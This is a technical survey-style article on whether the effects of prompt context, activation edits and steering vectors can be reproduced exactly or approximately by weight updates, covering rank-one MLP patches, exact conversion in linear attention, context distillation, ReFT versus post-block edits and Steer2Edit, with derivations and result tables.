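Instructions and examples at the start of a prompt change the hidden states of all the tokens that follow. This requires no code for editing activations, but the model has to process the added tokens or load their cached keys and values, and later tokens have to attend to them. If new weights could produce the same change, one could leave out the added tokens.

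The prompt-boundary argument does not rule out moving the effect of added context tokens into the weights. When the same context precedes every input, its effect at each token depends only on that context and the input so far, so each input string has only one correct set of next-token probabilities.

Repeated tokens can still prevent an exact match in a rotary model without a start token. When a context precedes the repeated token, the prediction can change as more copies draw attention away from the context. Fixed weights cannot reproduce this change once the context is removed.

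### An exact change for one token

For a single token, a change to the MLP's weights can reproduce the context's effect exactly, as Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning without training*. Take one layer, and let $z$ be the vector that the MLP receives at that token without the context. With the context, attention adds something different, so the MLP receives $z + \delta$. The MLP begins by multiplying its input by $W_1$, so a change $M$ to this matrix must satisfy

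$$(W_1 + M)\,z = W_1(z + \delta), \qquad \text{or} \qquad Mz = W_1\delta .$$

If $z$ is not zero, one solution is

$$M = \frac{W_1 \delta\, z^\top}{\|z\|^2},$$

because $z^\top z = \|z\|^2$. This matrix has rank one, since each of its columns is a multiple of $W_1\delta$. It is also the smallest solution, measured by the sum of squared entries, and it has no effect on inputs perpendicular to $z$.

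The MLP's hidden units now respond as if the context were present. But the residual stream also carries $z$ past the MLP, so the layer's output still lacks $\delta$. Adding $\delta$ to the output bias $b_2$ corrects this:

$$z + W_2 \max(0, (W_1 + M)z + b_1) + b_2 + \delta = (z + \delta) + W_2 \max(0, W_1(z+\delta) + b_1) + b_2 .$$

The next layer then starts from the correct state, and the same construction works there. Dherin and colleagues checked this on a ten-layer transformer trained to solve linear regression, and the two versions agreed to about $10^{-6}$ after each layer. Innocenti and Achour (2025) derived a similar rank-one update in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* and tested it on the same kind of problem.

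The theorem assumes very little about attention. A single equation $Mz = t$ has a solution $M$ for every target $t$ as long as $z$ is not zero, so $\delta$ could come from any source, including a recurrent layer. We therefore learn little from the result about how a transformer uses its context. It also doesn't save any computation, because finding $M$ requires $\delta$, and finding $\delta$ requires running the model with the context.

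### One matrix for several tokens

Both $z$ and $\delta$ vary from token to token, so the formula gives a different $M$ for each. That alone does not rule out a common matrix. Let $W_1$ be the identity, and suppose the context should shift the input $(1, 0)$ by $(0, 1)$ and leave $(0, 1)$ unchanged. The formula gives

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

for the first input and the zero matrix for the second. But the first matrix works for both, because the two inputs are perpendicular.

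Suppose a third input, $(1, 1)$, should also stay unchanged. It is the sum of the other two, so a matrix that meets the first two requirements must shift it by the sum of their shifts, $(0, 1)$. No single matrix can therefore meet all three requirements.

In general, a common matrix exists if and only if every linear relation among the inputs also holds among the required changes, meaning that $\sum_k c_k W_1\delta_k = 0$ whenever $\sum_k c_k z_k = 0$. If the inputs are linearly independent, the only relation among them is the trivial one, so a common matrix always exists. But at most $d$ vectors of length $d$ can be linearly independent, and a long text can have many more than $d$ tokens.

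When no exact solution exists, least squares finds the matrix that minimizes $\sum_k \|Mz_k - W_1\delta_k\|^2$. If the inputs span the whole space, there is only one:

$$M = \Big(\sum_k W_1\delta_k z_k^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_k z_k z_k^\top\Big)^{-1} .$$

For the three inputs above, its rows are $(0, 0)$ and $(2/3, -1/3)$.

| Input | Shift needed | Shift from the first input's matrix | Shift from least squares |
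|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 2/3) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, −1/3) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1/3) |

Least squares reduces the total squared error from 1 to 1/3, but now every token is slightly wrong.

Changing the bias $b_1$ as well would solve this example. If $M$ subtracts the second coordinate from itself and the bias adds $(0, 1)$, all three shifts are correct. But a fourth input at $(0, 0)$ would also move by $(0, 1)$, whether or not the context should affect it, which is the limit on affine patches described earlier.

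The failure applies only to matching the output of $W_1$. Other weights, such as those of extra hidden units, might still produce the right result. Dherin and colleagues write only that the update's dependence on the token suggests that no fixed update is exact in general.

### Gemma, Llama and other modern blocks

The proof for a full layer uses an output bias, which models such as Gemma and Llama do not have. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that other parameters can replace the bias. A Gemma MLP has two input matrices, and both receive the normalized state. A rank-one change to each makes the MLP respond as if the context were present.

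After the MLP, Gemma normalizes the output again and multiplies each entry by a learned scale. If $f_i$ is the $i$-th normalized entry before scaling, adding $\delta_i / f_i$ to its scale adds exactly $\delta_i$ to the $i$-th output entry. This fails if $f_i$ is zero and becomes unstable if $f_i$ is close to zero. In Llama and Falcon, a rank-one change to the MLP's output matrix adds the same $\delta_i$ to each entry without dividing by $f_i$.

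Goldwaser and colleagues also cover mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs, and blocks that run attention and the MLP in parallel. They found that the method fails for one kind of block, which normalizes the MLP's output and has no trainable scale. That output has a limited length, so it cannot make up for a large $\delta$.

In their main experiment, Gemma 3 1B wrote short texts, such as a Mars weather forecast in the voice of an annoyed robot. The patched model received only the current token, without the prompt or the earlier answer tokens. Before each step, the researchers computed new weights to reproduce the effect of this missing context. If the original and patched models predicted different next tokens, both continued with the original model's token.

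With 32-bit numbers, the models produced the same token every time. In bfloat16, 87.5% of their tokens matched, and a more stable version of the update raised this to 100%. Falcon-7B matched every token even in bfloat16.

These tests confirm the algebra but do not give a way to discard the context. Computing each patch required running the original model on the full context, which already produces the next token. Goldwaser and colleagues acknowledge that the patches depend on the token and must be recomputed at every step.

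### Thought patches

To get a reusable weight change, Dherin and colleagues fitted a single matrix to many tokens by least squares. They called it a thought patch and tested it on a one-layer transformer for linear regression. As they fitted it to more inputs, up to 100, its error on new inputs approached its error on the inputs used for fitting.

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, developed this into a method for language models. In each layer, the patch consists of a thought vector, which changes the output bias, and a thought matrix, which changes $W_1$. The method computes them from example inputs with their answers:

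1. Run the original model on the instruction and the examples, and record the attention outputs in every layer.
2. Run the patched model on the same examples without the instruction.
3. In the current layer, subtract the second set of attention outputs from the first, which gives $\delta$ for each token.
4. Add the mean of these differences to the output bias and the least-squares matrix to $W_1$, both multiplied by a step size. Then move to the next layer.

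Gemma has no output bias, so the researchers fitted a change to the MLP's output matrix to stand in for the thought vector. A penalty on large matrix entries can reduce overfitting. Each layer's patch accounts for the changes already made in the layers below it.

They tested the method on Gemma 3 1B. The translation rows give similarity to the correct English word, and the others give percentages.

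| Test | Instruction or dictionary in the prompt | Patched model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying three digits | 100 | 100 |
| French words into English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Spanish words into English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Countries and capitals | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Toxicity after rewriting (lower is better) | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| Invented dictionary, 32 entries | 100 | 91 |
| The same dictionary, reworded questions | – | 42.7 |

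The perfect arithmetic score is the best accuracy from ten update steps, each tested on only 20 problems. Mazzawi and colleagues call the translation and capital results highly comparable to prompting, which is hard to accept for capitals, where accuracy fell by 31 points. In the toxicity test, the rewritten sentences were also less similar to the reference versions than those produced by prompting (62.2 versus 68.1).

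The dictionary test is the most revealing, because the model could not have learned the invented entries beforehand. When the questions were reworded, accuracy was 100% for dictionaries of one or two entries, 83.3% for four and 53.0% for sixteen. The patch had apparently learned to answer certain forms of question rather than storing the dictionary in a generally usable way. Least squares determines $M$ only in the directions that the example inputs span, and reworded questions may depend on other directions. For sixteen entries or more, the researchers also had to reduce the solution to its 40 main components.

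The thought vector loses any variation between tokens, and Heyman and Vandeputte's measurements show that an instruction's effect can vary widely from token to token.

Mazzawi and colleagues point out that steering methods often average activation differences in the same way, and that the mean is the constant vector that minimizes squared error. This is a reason to choose the mean over other constants, but even the best constant may not be accurate enough.

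### Exact conversion in linear attention

One type of attention allows a context to become a fixed parameter with no loss. Linear attention omits the softmax and weights each value by the plain dot product of query and key, so the output is

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} u_j (k_j^\top q_i) = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} u_j k_j^\top\Big) q_i .$$

A context adds its own terms to the sum in brackets. These terms form a matrix,

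$$B = \sum_{c \,\in\, \text{context}} u_c k_c^\top ,$$

that is the same for every input, because in a causal model the context's states do not depend on later tokens. One can therefore delete the context and add $B$ to the sum. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, do this in every layer. With rotary encoding, they also rotate the keys in $B$ to account for their distance from the input.

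The existing matrices cannot store $B$, because all-zero input states produce zero keys and values whatever the matrices are, but $B$ is generally nonzero. Chen and colleagues therefore add $B$ as a new bias inside the attention block, which makes the model about 1% larger and requires software that supports the extra term. They compare this to starting a recurrent network from a saved state.

In their tests, the converted model's logits, the scores that the last softmax turns into probabilities, differed from the original's only by rounding errors of at most a few parts per million. Another test used sequences in which certain letters always had the same successor, which the model had to learn from the context. A 12-layer model predicted these successors correctly 99.95% of the time with the context, 2.23% without it, and 99.95% after conversion.

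Chen and colleagues looked for one weight change that works for all inputs. Dherin and colleagues present their theorem as a counterpoint, since the MLP can absorb a context that the attention weights cannot, but their MLP patch works for one token, so the two results are about different questions. Even in linear attention, the patch varies from token to token, because the context adds $Bq_i$ to the attention output and the MLP receives $z$, not $q_i$.

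### What softmax changes

Suppose a context token with state 8 comes before three tokens with states 2, 4 and 6. One layer adds up the states so far, as linear attention can, and another averages them, as softmax attention does when all scores are equal.

| | Sums | Averages |
|---|---|---|
| Without the context | 2, 6, 12 | 2, 3, 4 |
| With the context | 10, 14, 20 | 5, 4.67, 5 |
| Difference | 8, 8, 8 | 3, 1.67, 1 |

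A constant reproduces the context's effect on the sums but not on the averages, because the context and the input tokens share a denominator in the averages. The context's effect on the averages therefore depends on the input tokens, and the λ formula describes the same dependence for a learned prefix.

Normalization alone would not prevent the added tokens' effect from being moved into the weights. In this example, storing two numbers is enough, 8 to add to the total and 1 to add to the count. Some versions of linear attention also divide by a total, and Chen and colleagues handle them with a second bias in the denominator.

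Real softmax scores cause a further problem, because the amounts to add depend on the query. For a query $q$, the context adds

$$\sum_c e^{q^\top k_c/\sqrt{d_k}}\, u_c \quad \text{to the numerator and} \quad \sum_c e^{q^\top k_c/\sqrt{d_k}} \quad \text{to the denominator.}$$

In linear attention, $B$ combines all the context tokens into one matrix that works for every query. The exponentials in softmax attention do not combine this way, so an exact calculation generally requires storing the key and value of each context token, which is the same as keeping the context in the cache.

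Chen and colleagues approximated the exponentials in GPT-2 with a fixed set of simpler functions. Removing the context changed the logits by 16.56%, and adding the approximate biases reduced this error to 9.17%. They say the approximation may not be accurate enough for practical use, but suggest it as a starting point for fine-tuning.

### Distilling a fixed prompt

Training offers a more flexible approximation. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes context distillation as using one model in two roles, as a teacher with the context in its prompt and a student that learns to behave the same way without it. Training on a single question can teach the student little more than that answer, so it needs many different questions to absorb the context itself. Chen and colleagues cite an early paper from 2022 that called the technique "prompt injection", a term that now usually refers to an attack.

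Each new context normally needs its own training run, which *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes as too slow for interactive use. The paper instead proposes training a single mapping that handles new contexts without further optimization.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, let the student write its own answers during training. Let $x$ be the question, $c$ the context and $y$ an answer that the student has written without seeing $c$. The loss for this answer is

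$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, p(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $q$ and $p$ are the student's and teacher's next-token probabilities. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero only when the two are equal, so zero loss on every possible string would be an output match. Older methods train on answers written by the teacher, so the student gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes.

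The researchers distilled two system prompts, one for medical multiple-choice questions and one for safety classification on datasets of hate speech and offensive tweets. They tested each on 500 held-out questions from the same datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task and model | No prompt | With prompt | Older distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
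| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

The distilled models did better than the prompted ones in every row. This is useful in practice but is evidence against an output match, because a student with the teacher's probabilities would also have the teacher's accuracy. For Llama-3.2-3B on the safety task, the 13.6-point gap means the two models answered at least 13.6% of the questions differently. Ye and colleagues report no direct measure of how close the probabilities were.

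They saw the same pattern when the context was a list of lessons from earlier math problems, up to 16,384 tokens long. The most useful list raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 75.0% to 79.0% when it was in the prompt, and to 80.9% after distillation. Ye and colleagues suggest that the distilled model gained from training problems that the original model had not seen. They also chose the training checkpoint with the highest test accuracy, which favors the distilled models.

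On IFEval, a different kind of task, the same model scored 81.3% before distillation and 80.8% after. Ye and colleagues count this as a success because training did little damage to other skills. But to fully replace the context, the distilled model would also have to match the prompted model on these inputs, and the paper doesn't report the prompted model's IFEval score.

*When Context Returns* (2026) reports that a distilled model can also do worse when its prompt includes the context again. The paper argues that the model's output should stay the same with or without the context, and a training method designed for this reduced the harm in 12 of 14 setups. The average reduction was 7.2 percentage points.

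An exact conversion would not have this stability either. If the student matches the teacher on every input, giving the student the context has the same effect as giving the teacher the context twice. In linear attention, for example, the converted model would add $B$ from its stored bias and roughly $B$ again from the tokens in the prompt.

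## How closely do weight updates and activation edits agree in experiments?

So far, the aim has been to move an edit's effect into the weights. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, the most detailed comparison of weight updates and activation edits, instead looks for edits to hidden states that give the same behavior as full fine-tuning.

### The term that an edit before the MLP misses

Most current models use the gated type of MLP described earlier for Llama, known as a gated linear unit or GLU:

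$$\mathrm{GLU}(h) = W_d\, m, \qquad m = \phi(W_g h) \odot W_u h ,$$

where $\phi$ is the activation function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. To shorten the formulas, let $c = \phi'(W_g h) \odot W_u h$ and $e = \phi(W_g h)$. Adding a small vector $\delta$ to the MLP's input changes its output by about

$$W_d\big[\,c \odot (W_g \delta) + e \odot (W_u \delta)\,\big],$$

and small changes to the three matrices change it by about

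$$W_d\big[\,c \odot (\Delta W_g h) + e \odot (\Delta W_u h)\,\big] + (\Delta W_d)\,m .$$

The brackets have the same form, but the first formula has no term corresponding to $(\Delta W_d)m$. Suppose the MLP has one hidden unit and $W_d = (1, 0)^\top$, so its output always lies along the first coordinate. When $m = 5$, changing $W_d$ to $(1, 0.1)^\top$ adds $(0, 0.5)$ to the output. No edit to the MLP's input can add this vector, but an edit to its output can.

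The example exaggerates the problem. Real MLPs have more hidden units than outputs, so $W_d$ can usually produce outputs in every direction. An edit chosen separately for each token could therefore often make up for the missing term, though a single low-rank function applied to all tokens generally could not.

Both formulas are first-order approximations, which is why the paper calls its theory local. For example, if an MLP just multiplies its input by two weights, raising both by 1% raises the output by 2.01%, close to the first-order estimate of 2%. Raising both by 50% raises the output by 125%, but the estimate is 100%.

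Neither formula contains a position index, so the analysis gives the weights no new way to tell positions apart.

### Overwriting states with fine-tuned ones

To study which edits could work, the paper defines an oracle edit,

$$\delta_{\text{oracle}} = h_{\text{FT}} - h_{\text{base}},$$

the difference between the fine-tuned and the original hidden state. Adding it replaces one state with the other, so it gives a state match by construction. It is a theoretical tool, since computing it requires running the fine-tuned model.

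If the oracle edits several layers, each edit has to account for the edits in earlier layers. Suppose the input is 1, and each of two layers multiplies it by 2 in the original model and by 3 after fine-tuning. The states are 2 and 4 in the original model and 3 and 9 in the fine-tuned one, so the differences are 1 and 5. Adding 1 after the original model's first layer gives 3, which its second layer turns into 6. The second edit should then be 3 to reach 9, since adding 5 would give 11.

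For the oracle, adding a vector to the MLP's output has the same effect as adding it after the whole block, because the vector is freely chosen and ends up in the same residual stream either way. The paper acknowledges this in its appendix but argues for making the edit after the block, once the MLP's output has rejoined the residual stream. In a Llama model, the MLP's output was only 40% to 70% as large as the block's output, and the paper concludes that an edit to the MLP's output misses the rest, which does not follow for the oracle.

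The location matters when the edit depends on the vector it acts on. Before the MLP's output is added to the residual stream, that vector is the MLP's output alone. If $W_d$ were zero, this output would always be zero, so the edit could only add a constant. After the addition, the edit can also use what attention and earlier layers contributed. But it receives only the sum, so a linear edit can't always recover the MLP's part exactly unless that part and the rest lie in subspaces that share only the zero vector.

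*Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, an earlier blog post by Adila and Cooper, reports that the oracle's shifts lay close to a low-dimensional subspace. When they replaced the oracle with the best linear function from hidden states to shifts, the edited model's next-token probabilities were about as far from the fine-tuned model's as ReFT's were, or somewhat further. The later paper concludes that linear edits are enough to recover fine-tuned behavior, but it bases this on accuracy. These findings can both be true, because equal accuracy is a much weaker standard than matching outputs.

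### How close the trained edits came

The paper's practical method adds $W_2\,\phi(W_1 h)$ to the hidden state after every block. In the main experiments, the rank is 8 and $\phi$ is the identity, which makes the edit linear. The formula has no position set $P$, so the edit appears to act at every token of the prompt and answer.

An edit that acts everywhere is also much easier to store in weights. In a model without normalization, weights can reproduce the linear version exactly. Let $M = I + W_2 W_1$, and suppose $M$ is invertible. The new model passes on $h$ instead of the edited state $Mh$, and its later matrices are changed to compensate. Every later matrix $W$ that reads from the residual stream, including the final output matrix, becomes $WM$, and every later matrix $O$ that writes to it becomes $M^{-1}O$. Both $M$ and $M^{-1}$ differ from the identity by a matrix of rank at most 8,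 so each change is a rank-8 LoRA update. Normalization prevents an exact match because $h$ and $Mh$ have different lengths. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) states a related theorem under an assumption of local linearity. The construction fails if the edit acts only at chosen positions, because the new matrices would also transform the unedited states.

The experiments covered four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and six benchmarks of question answering, mathematics and nested list operations. On average, the post-block edit came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning while training at most 0.04% as many parameters. The table gives the average difference from full fine-tuning for the three smaller models.

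| Model | LoRA | ReFT | Post-block edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −0.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −0.9 |

The averages make the agreement look closer than it is, because differences in opposite directions cancel. With Llama-3.2-1B, the post-block edit scored 2.0 points below full fine-tuning on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 1.9 points above it on WinoGrande, where the model chooses between two words. If we ignore the signs, the average difference per benchmark is about one point for all three models. The agreement with Gemma on WinoGrande also means little, because every method scored between 49% and 52%, about what guessing would give.

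The paper also claims that its method consistently outperforms LoRA, but LoRA did better on Qwen3-4B. Each figure for full fine-tuning comes from a single run, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise.

A simpler version adds one constant vector after each block. Its average score was 1.7 to 4.7 points below that of full fine-tuning across the four models. If it adds the vector at every token, the vector is an output bias on each MLP, which weights can store exactly.

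### What separates ReFT from the post-block edit?

ReFT performed notably poorly. With Llama-3.2-1B, it scored 49.3 on ListOps, a task built on nested list expressions, while the post-block edit scored 65.4. Adila and Cooper class ReFT as an edit to the MLP's output and attribute the post-block edit's advantage to its being applied after the skip connection.

But *ReFT* defines its edit at the same place, the hidden state that a layer outputs. The later paper credits ReFT with choosing the residual stream by experiment. If the baseline followed ReFT's definition, both methods edited the same site, so the site cannot explain the gap. If it edited the MLP's output instead, it was not the published ReFT.

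Most other differences are small. The researchers applied ReFT in every layer with the same rank. Requiring orthonormal rows does not limit which functions LoReFT can express, although the researchers describe their own form as more flexible because it drops this requirement. LoReFT also has a bias term, which the linear post-block formula lacks.

The positions do differ, since for ReFT the researchers chose between editing only the last prompt token and editing the first seven and last seven. Editing so few positions could explain much of the gap. The ListOps results fit this explanation, because ReFT leaves most of a long expression's tokens unedited while the model computes the expression's value. The paper does not discuss the effect of position, and its limitations section mentions only that its gains combine a choice of site with the use of every layer.

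The instruction-following results fit this less well. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 52,000 instructions and compared its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The model won 10.96% of the comparisons with ReFT in all layers, 11.00% with the linear post-block edit and 11.49% with full fine-tuning. The standard errors were around half a percentage point. If ReFT edited only a few positions here too, the restriction barely lowered its win rate.

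### Training both at once

Combining a weight update with an activation edit can also reach a target that neither reaches alone. Suppose a layer returns $x + F(x)$, where the MLP computes $F(x) = \max(0, x)$, and the target is $2x + F(x)$, which is 3 at $x = 1$ and −2 at $x = -1$. Changing the MLP's output weight rescales $F(x)$ but leaves the output at $x = -1$ unchanged at −1. A linear edit after the block multiplies the whole sum by some $\beta$, giving $2\beta$ and $-\beta$, and no single $\beta$ makes these 3 and −2. Halving the MLP's output and doubling the sum gives both target values. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* proves a general version of this result for a single layer with fixed $F$.

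Simply training the edit and LoRA together brought little benefit. On 100 WinoGrande prompts, their shifts were highly correlated. At the start of training, the same errors drive the updates to both, so they learn to shift activations in the same directions. The researchers therefore confined the edit to directions that LoRA's output matrix $B$ does not use.

The paper reports a gain of up to 3.8 percentage points from this combination. That figure matches the BoolQ result with Llama-3.2-1B, where rank-8 LoRA scored 84.7 and the combination scored 88.5. But rank-16 LoRA, with slightly more parameters than the combination, scored 88.4. Across nine pairs of model and benchmark, the combination beat every method used alone in three, by at most 0.6 points. It tied with the best of them in two and did worse than the best in four.

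### One direction, different amounts

Accuracy is a poor measure of how a weight update changes hidden states. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* (ICML 2026) analyzes these changes for rank-one LoRA updates in linear attention. It proves that updates to the value or output matrix shift every state along one fixed direction, whatever the data. Updates to the query or key matrix shift states in directions that depend on the context.

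A short derivation shows why. Let $W_O$ be the output matrix, and change the value matrix by $y w^\top$. The value at position $j$ changes by $(w^\top h_j)\,y$, so the attention block's output at position $i$ changes by

$$\Big[\sum_{j \le i} (k_j^\top q_i)(w^\top h_j)\Big]\, W_O\, y .$$

The bracket is a single number. It varies with position, but $W_O y$ does not. If the query matrix changes by $y w^\top$ instead, the output changes by

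$$(w^\top h_i)\; W_O \sum_{j \le i} (k_j^\top y)\, u_j ,$$

where the sum mixes the values of the context tokens, so the direction depends on them. The value result also holds for softmax attention, as long as the layer's input is fixed. One only has to replace $k_j^\top q_i$ with the attention share $\alpha_{ij}$, which does not depend on the values.

A value update can therefore supply the right direction for a position-restricted edit that adds a constant $v$. Getting the amount right is harder, because the coefficient on $v$ should be 1 at positions in $P$ and 0 elsewhere. Suppose attention is uniform, and $w^\top h_j$ is 1 at one token and 0 at all others. The table shows how much of $v$ each position receives in this case.

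| Token with $w^\top h_j = 1$ | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

In both rows, the shift continues at later positions. Stopping it requires a gate, which a rank-one value update does not contain.

Some edits, such as activation addition, change direction from one position to the next. To match them in one layer, a value update needs a rank at least as large as the number of linearly independent directions, so a single rank-one update is not enough. Query and key updates can produce different directions at different positions, but only directions available from the context's value vectors. In the paper's experiments, query and key updates needed larger weight changes than value updates to have comparable effects on behavior. When all the attention matrices were trainable, the combined effect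 was not simply the sum of the effects of the two kinds of update.

### Turning weight updates into vectors

If a LoRA update shifted all hidden states by nearly the same vector, ordinary steering could replace it. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) try this in *First-Order Steering*. They multiply a LoRA update by a strength $s$ and calculate how fast each hidden state changes as $s$ rises from zero. This rate depends on the input, so they average it over many sampled activations and use the average as a steering vector.

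The mean squared error from averaging is at most $L^2Q^2/2$, where $L$ is the greatest distance between two sampled inputs and $Q$ bounds how quickly the rate changes with the input. A second bound covers the error from ignoring higher-order effects of $s$. Neither error is small when an update acts mainly at a few positions. For example, if LoRA shifts one token by 10 and leaves nine others unchanged, applying the average shift of 1 to every token gives 90% of the squared error of applying no shift.

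Some trained updates come close to a constant vector. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) tested whether models could use facts that their fine-tuning data only implied. Learned steering vectors did at least as well as LoRA on the tasks without a backdoor (a behavior tied to a trigger in the prompt). A forum post, *unsupervised discovery of steering vectors*, found that about a quarter of the LoRA adapters trained to produce unusual answers corresponded to a vector one could extract by averaging activation differences. Some of the others changed behavior in an understandable way but did not reduce to such a vector.

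*Why Steering Works* compares steering vectors, LoRA and ordinary updates to one MLP matrix as their strength varies. All three gave similar curves in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Preference for a target concept at first rose in proportion to strength, then levelled off, while the ability to give a valid answer peaked near zero strength and then declined. Similar curves suggest similar trade-offs, but two methods can produce the same curve while changing different states on different prompts.

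### Turning vectors into weight updates

*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) converts in the opposite direction, from steering vectors to weight changes, which is closer to the problem of moving an edit into the weights. It computes rank-one weight changes without training. Each layer has one steering vector $v$ for the attention block and another for the MLP. Each vector is the difference between the block's average output on answers that show the desired behavior and its average output on answers that do not.

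The method treats each attention head's output matrix, and each hidden unit's output weights, as a separate component $W$. It changes each one by

$$\Delta W = \lambda\, \hat v\, \hat k^\top, \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{\|v\|}, \qquad \hat k = \frac{W^\top v}{\|W^\top v\|} .$$

The vector $\hat v$ makes the component's output change only along the steering direction, and $\hat k$ makes the size of the change depend on the input. To set $\lambda$, the method takes the cosine $g$ between $v$ and the component's output on an average input. It ignores components with a small cosine, strengthens those that point along $v$ and weakens those that point against it:

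$$\lambda = \operatorname{sign}(g)\, \frac{\max(|g| - \rho\alpha,\, 0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)} .$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, cosines of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.6 give $\lambda = 1$, 0 and −2.

This is not a way of storing $h + v$ in the weights. Substituting $\hat k$ shows that the edit multiplies the component's existing output along $v$ by a constant:

$$\hat v^\top (W + \Delta W)\, x = \Big(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\|W^\top \hat v\|}\Big)\, \hat v^\top W x ,$$

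where $x$ is the component's input. A steering vector adds the same amount even where this output is zero, but the weight edit then adds nothing. The weight edit's effect can vary between positions, but it follows what the component was already doing there, not a chosen set $P$.

Sun and colleagues compared their method with three steering methods on three goals, testing two models on each goal. At equal performance on unrelated tasks, their method beat the best steering method by an average of 17.2% on refusing harmful requests under attack, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning. They tested refusals against two automated jailbreak methods and measured truthfulness by whether the model gave a true answer more probability than a plausible false one. The edits for refusal and truthfulness were concentrated in a few attention heads, while shorter reasoning required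 changes to many MLP units across the layers.

These results support editing the weights, but they don't show that the edits are equivalent to steering. A model that reproduced the steered states would have the same trade-off between the target behavior and other skills, but the model edited with Steer2Edit had a better one. Thought patches also turn activation differences into weight changes, but they are meant to match the original effect. Testing whether Steer2Edit reproduces steering would require comparing the edited model's hidden states or next-token probabilities with those of the steered model.

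### A test that would isolate position

None of these experiments varies only the positions while keeping the edit function, layer and parameter count fixed, and then trains LoRA to imitate each edited model. Huang and colleagues partly tested the effect of position by moving ReFT edits to random positions, but they did not train weights to reproduce the edited models.

Such a test could work as follows:

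1. Train a rank-8 LoReFT edit in one middle layer, with the same data and a tied set of parameters, in several versions. Let it act at all tokens, at the first seven prompt tokens, at the last seven, and at seven random ones.
2. Freeze each edited model as a teacher. Train a LoRA student at several ranks to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, and a second set of students to match its hidden states.
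3. On new prompts, measure the remaining divergence from the teacher and divide it by the divergence between the teacher and the untuned model. A ratio of 0 means an output match on those prompts, and 1 means the student is no closer than the untuned model.
4. Repeat the test with and without a start token, and with and without a template that marks the end of the prompt.

The version that edits all tokens is a control. If LoRA cannot reproduce even that edit, then restricting the edit to certain positions is not the main problem. Each version also needs its own learning rate, since an edit at seven tokens receives a different training signal from one at several hundred.

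The test data should include identical strings with different prompt boundaries. For these, one can calculate the smallest possible error before training anything. If boundary $k$ occurs with frequency $f_k$ and the teacher then has next-token probabilities $p_k$, no fixed-weight student $q$ can do better than

$$\min_q \sum_k f_k\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_k \,\|\, q) = \sum_k f_k\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_k \,\|\, \bar p), \qquad \bar p = \sum_k f_k\, p_k .$$

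In the earlier example, the edited model gave "blue" a probability of 80% with one boundary and 40% with the other. If we count only whether the next token is "blue", the student's minimum error is 0.086 when the two boundaries are equally common and 0.033 when the first occurs nine times out of ten. A student whose error stays above the minimum may need a higher rank or better training, but a student at the minimum cannot improve unless the input marks where the prompt ends.
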